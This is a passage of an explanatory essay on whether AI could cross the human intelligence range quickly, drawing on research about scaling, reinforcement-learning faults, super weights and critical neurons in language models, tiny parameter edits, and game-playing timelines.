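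Nobody can measure a zoological IQ, and the physical substitutes are poor. Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450. Chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500, so the smallest of the men's brains was 550 larger than a large chimpanzee's. The human range is therefore nearly as wide as the gap between humans and chimpanzees. But brain volume is only weakly related to intelligence among people, as the calculation for Down syndrome showed. The encephalisation quotient, which adjusts brain size for body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is larger than the gap between chimpanzees and mice when measured as a difference (5 units against 2), but smaller when measured as a ratio (3 times against 5 times).

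If the human range is as wide as Alexander suggests, steady progress in AI would take a long time to cross it. But evolution would then have produced a huge gain in intelligence in a few million years, so intelligence might be easy to increase once the basic design exists. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but is easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. This would be a real argument for rapid progress in AI, but its evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans, not the differences among humans. Grace similarly suggests, in reply to a reader, that the best human surpasses the best chimpanzee because of improvements in design, whereas people who fall short of the best human may merely deviate from a design they share.

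### Whether the best AI can be a broken copy

The reader who objected to the example of dead brains also argued, more convincingly, that computers might quickly become better instances of their own design, and that one design might allow a wider range of intelligence than exists among humans. An AI at the bottom of the human range could then be like the rocket car with a broken tank after all, performing far below what its design allows.

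Grace replied that a broken object is easy to fix because a good design for it already exists. The most advanced AI is by definition the best that anyone has built. With so much effort going into AI, it would be strange if developers had a good design but only broken, easily fixed copies of it.

The history of language models since then suggests that this happens, at least to some extent. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model uses to turn input into output. The researchers used the same amount of computing power to train Chinchilla, a model with a quarter as many parameters, on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Chinchilla scored about 67.5 percent and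 Gopher 60 percent. The two models had nearly the same architecture, so Chinchilla was mainly a better instance of an existing design.

Reinforcement learning provides a clearer example of a technical fault. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, and the successful kinds of attempt are made more likely. In large projects, some processors generate the attempts while others update the model. The two groups run different software, and small rounding differences lead them to assign slightly different probabilities to the same word. The training method divides one probability by the other to estimate how much the model has changed since it made the attempt. If rounding alone makes the two probabilities 0.50 and 0.48, the ratio is about 1.04 instead of 1, even though the model has not changed.

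Researchers at the company MiniMax found that the mismatch was worst in the model's last layer, and reduced it by using more precise numbers there. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested this repair on a model with eight billion parameters. They measured the share of attempts at 1,000 maths problems that succeeded, and fitted this curve to the results:

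success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the computing power used so far, M is the amount needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the rate rises. A is the ceiling that the success rate would approach with unlimited computing power. The repair raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. According to the fitted curve, the model with the fault could not have reached 0.61 however long training continued. The ceiling is an extrapolation, though, and the researchers did not observe it directly.

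So the best available system can have a fault that many capable people have overlooked, and Grace's answer is too confident. But both repairs made much less difference than treating phenylketonuria does. Each removed about a fifth of the failures, cutting errors from 40 to 32.5 percent in the first case and from 48 to 39 percent in the second. They are also unlikely to be typical, because researchers have more reason to publish a repair that helped than one that made no difference.

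Neither repair was quick, either. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find the right balance between model size and the amount of training text. When nobody knows what is wrong, finding a fault takes the same kind of research as finding an improvement, and the distinction between repair and design matters much less. Programmers do often fix errors that had stopped a model from learning almost anything, and the gain can be dramatic. But they usually recognise such an error because they know how well the method ought to work, so the fix restores a design that was already good.

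### Removing a few parts from a language model

A fault in training software affects a model throughout its development, as a mutation does a child. Researchers have also damaged finished models to find out how much depends on individual parts. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting just one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion parameters, or weights, to zero left the model unable to write coherent text. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than that one, had little effect. The researchers called the critical weight a super weight and found between one and six in each model they list.

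*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in models divided into thousands of small subnetworks, called experts. For each piece of text, the model uses only a few experts in each layer. The table gives average scores before any parts were removed, after the critical parts were removed, and after other parts were removed.

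| Model | Critical parts removed | Score before | Score after | Score after removing other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 weight | 70.1 | 35.1 | 69.2 (7,000 large weights) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 experts | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 (random experts) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 experts | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 (random experts) |

The rows can't be compared because the scores come from different sets of tests. The damage to Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, from 89.6 to 42.4, but lowered some of its other scores by only a few points.

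These parts matter so much because the whole network depends on a signal they produce. In Llama-7B, the super weight multiplies an already large value in an early layer, and the enormous result passes through all the later layers at the same size. Without the super weight, this value shrinks by 75 percent, and the model starts to favour common words and punctuation whatever the context. The intact model completed "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold", at a probability of 81.4 percent, but without the super weight its first choice was "the", at 9.0 percent. When Yu and colleagues restored the large value without the super weight, the average score recovered only to 50.1, so the weight must have other effects too. The super experts produce similarly extreme values, which later layers need in order to distribute their attention across a text.

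In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for critical neurons in 21 models. Neurons are the small computing units in a network's layers. The researchers ranked them by how strongly each reacted to noise in the input, then switched them off from the top of the list until the model became at least ten times worse at predicting text. Switching off three neurons was enough in several models, including one with more than 1.1 billion neurons, but a model with 32 billion parameters required 28.

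The decline could be abrupt. When asked for the capital of France, one large model gave "Paris" a probability of 74 percent after losing its first critical neuron, 46 percent after losing the second, and 0.0005 percent after losing the third. IQ in fragile X syndrome seems to fall more gradually as FMRP decreases. But the search for critical neurons was designed to stop at a collapse, so it was bound to find combinations that cause one.

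Much of a model can nevertheless be unimportant for a given task. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) removed half the experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, and the models' scores on writing computer code fell by no more than 2 percent. They removed the experts that contributed least to the output, so they probably spared any super experts. Similarly, one changed letter in a human genome can cause a severe disability, yet the woman Jin and colleagues described had an extra copy of six million letters and no apparent ill effects.

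Super weights may not exist in every model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed that five models collapsed when they removed the weights Yu and colleagues had listed. Removing the largest weights from five other models had no measurable effect. But a super weight is not necessarily the largest weight, so this simpler method could have missed super weights in those models.

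Removing a super weight is also an imperfect parallel to a genetic disorder, because it happens after training is complete. A child with fragile X syndrome has lacked FMRP since before birth. A model trained from the start without that weight would probably learn to do without it. The Rett syndrome experiment is a closer comparison, because it changed a brain that had already developed.

With that qualification, the damaged Llama-7B is almost exactly like the broken rocket car. Restoring one number raises its average score from 35.1 to 70.1, but building the model still took an enormous amount of work. Its ability comes from its billions of other weights, which Meta set by training it on about a trillion pieces of text. Putting the same number into an untrained network would achieve nothing.

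### Small edits that improve a model

Researchers can search for improvements in an artificial network far more easily than in a person, since they can change any weight and test the result within minutes. Yu and colleagues tried this with the super weight, multiplying it by factors from 0 to 3. In each of the models they show, strengthening the weight by some factor improved the average score, but only by a tiny amount, whereas removing it lowers Llama-7B's score by 35 points.

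Subramanian and colleagues tried a less crude method. They trained two models to answer four-choice school science questions, changing only selected weights. The smaller model scored about 61 percent before training.

| Weights allowed to change in the smaller model | Score after training |
|---|---|
| The 100 largest | 25% |
| The 4,096 largest | 26% |
| 4,096 chosen at random from the layers where most of the largest are found | 64% |

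Training the weights thought to be most important destroyed the model's ability to answer, while training random ones improved it slightly. A coordinated adjustment to whole layers did better still, scoring 67 to 69 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The parts whose loss does the most harm are therefore not necessarily the best ones to train.

There are two reasons for caution about this experiment. The researchers selected the 100 weights by size, but Yu and colleagues had found only two super weights in the smaller model, so nearly all of the 100 were large but not super weights. The researchers also used the same learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a weight, for every method, and very sensitive weights may need much smaller steps.

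The best evidence that a tiny edit can bring a large gain comes from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026). They used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7.6 billion parameters, by adjusting only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Its score on GSM8K rose from 76 to 91 percent. Adjusting a single number raised the score by about 4 percentage points.

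The size of this gain is uncertain. Another table in the paper gives the same model, before this training, a score of 88.2 percent on GSM8K, taken from other researchers' tests. From that baseline, the 13 numbers added less than 4 points. Much of the larger gain may therefore depend on how the testers posed the questions or read the answers. The improvement was still substantial on harder material, where the average across six maths tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2 percent.

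Changing 13 numbers can also change a huge number of weights at once, because each number controls how strongly the method applies a fixed pattern of adjustments, and many layers share the same numbers.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems, and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Very small edits helped larger models much more than smaller ones, and Llama models gained little when training could change fewer than five numbers. The Qwen models' original training may also have included similar problems. On this account, the model is another rocket car, with most of its maths ability already built in but not fully used.

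Finding the right 13 numbers also took work. During training, the model attempted each of about 7,500 GSM8K problems four times in each of three rounds, for about 90,000 attempts in all. The original model's developers had already put far more work into training the rest of it.

No edit of this kind has yet improved a model as much as removing a super weight damages one. The reader who disagreed with Grace was right that a small change can release unused ability in an AI system, and that could sometimes produce a sudden jump. But the experiment also suggests that developers would have to build a better model to get much larger gains. Adjusting 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of the gain from adjusting all of them, and even the full adjustment left the model failing almost half the problems.

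### How long AI takes to cross the human range

The time AI takes to cross the human range is better evidence about its speed than any comparison of brains. In the games that AI Impacts examined, it took decades. Chess programs needed about 40 years to rise from a rating of 1300, above a beginner's 800, to a world champion's 2800. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range, and draughts programs took about 40 years to get from respectable amateur to world class. Some recent changes have been much faster. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, people can solve all the tasks in its ARC-AGI-3 test, while the best AI score was 0.5 percent in March 2026. By September it was 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, and 99.9 percent with additional software for managing the model's context. One such test does not cover the whole range from the least to the most able people, but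 results like these are a good reason to take fast progress seriously. They do not show that the human range is narrow, because the time needed to cross it depends on how much work developers put in as well as how much is required, and companies now spend far more on AI than anyone spent on chess programs. The results would also be equally good evidence about speed if human brains differed from one another as much as a mouse's differs from a chimpanzee's, so they do not support an argument that starts from the similarity of human brains.
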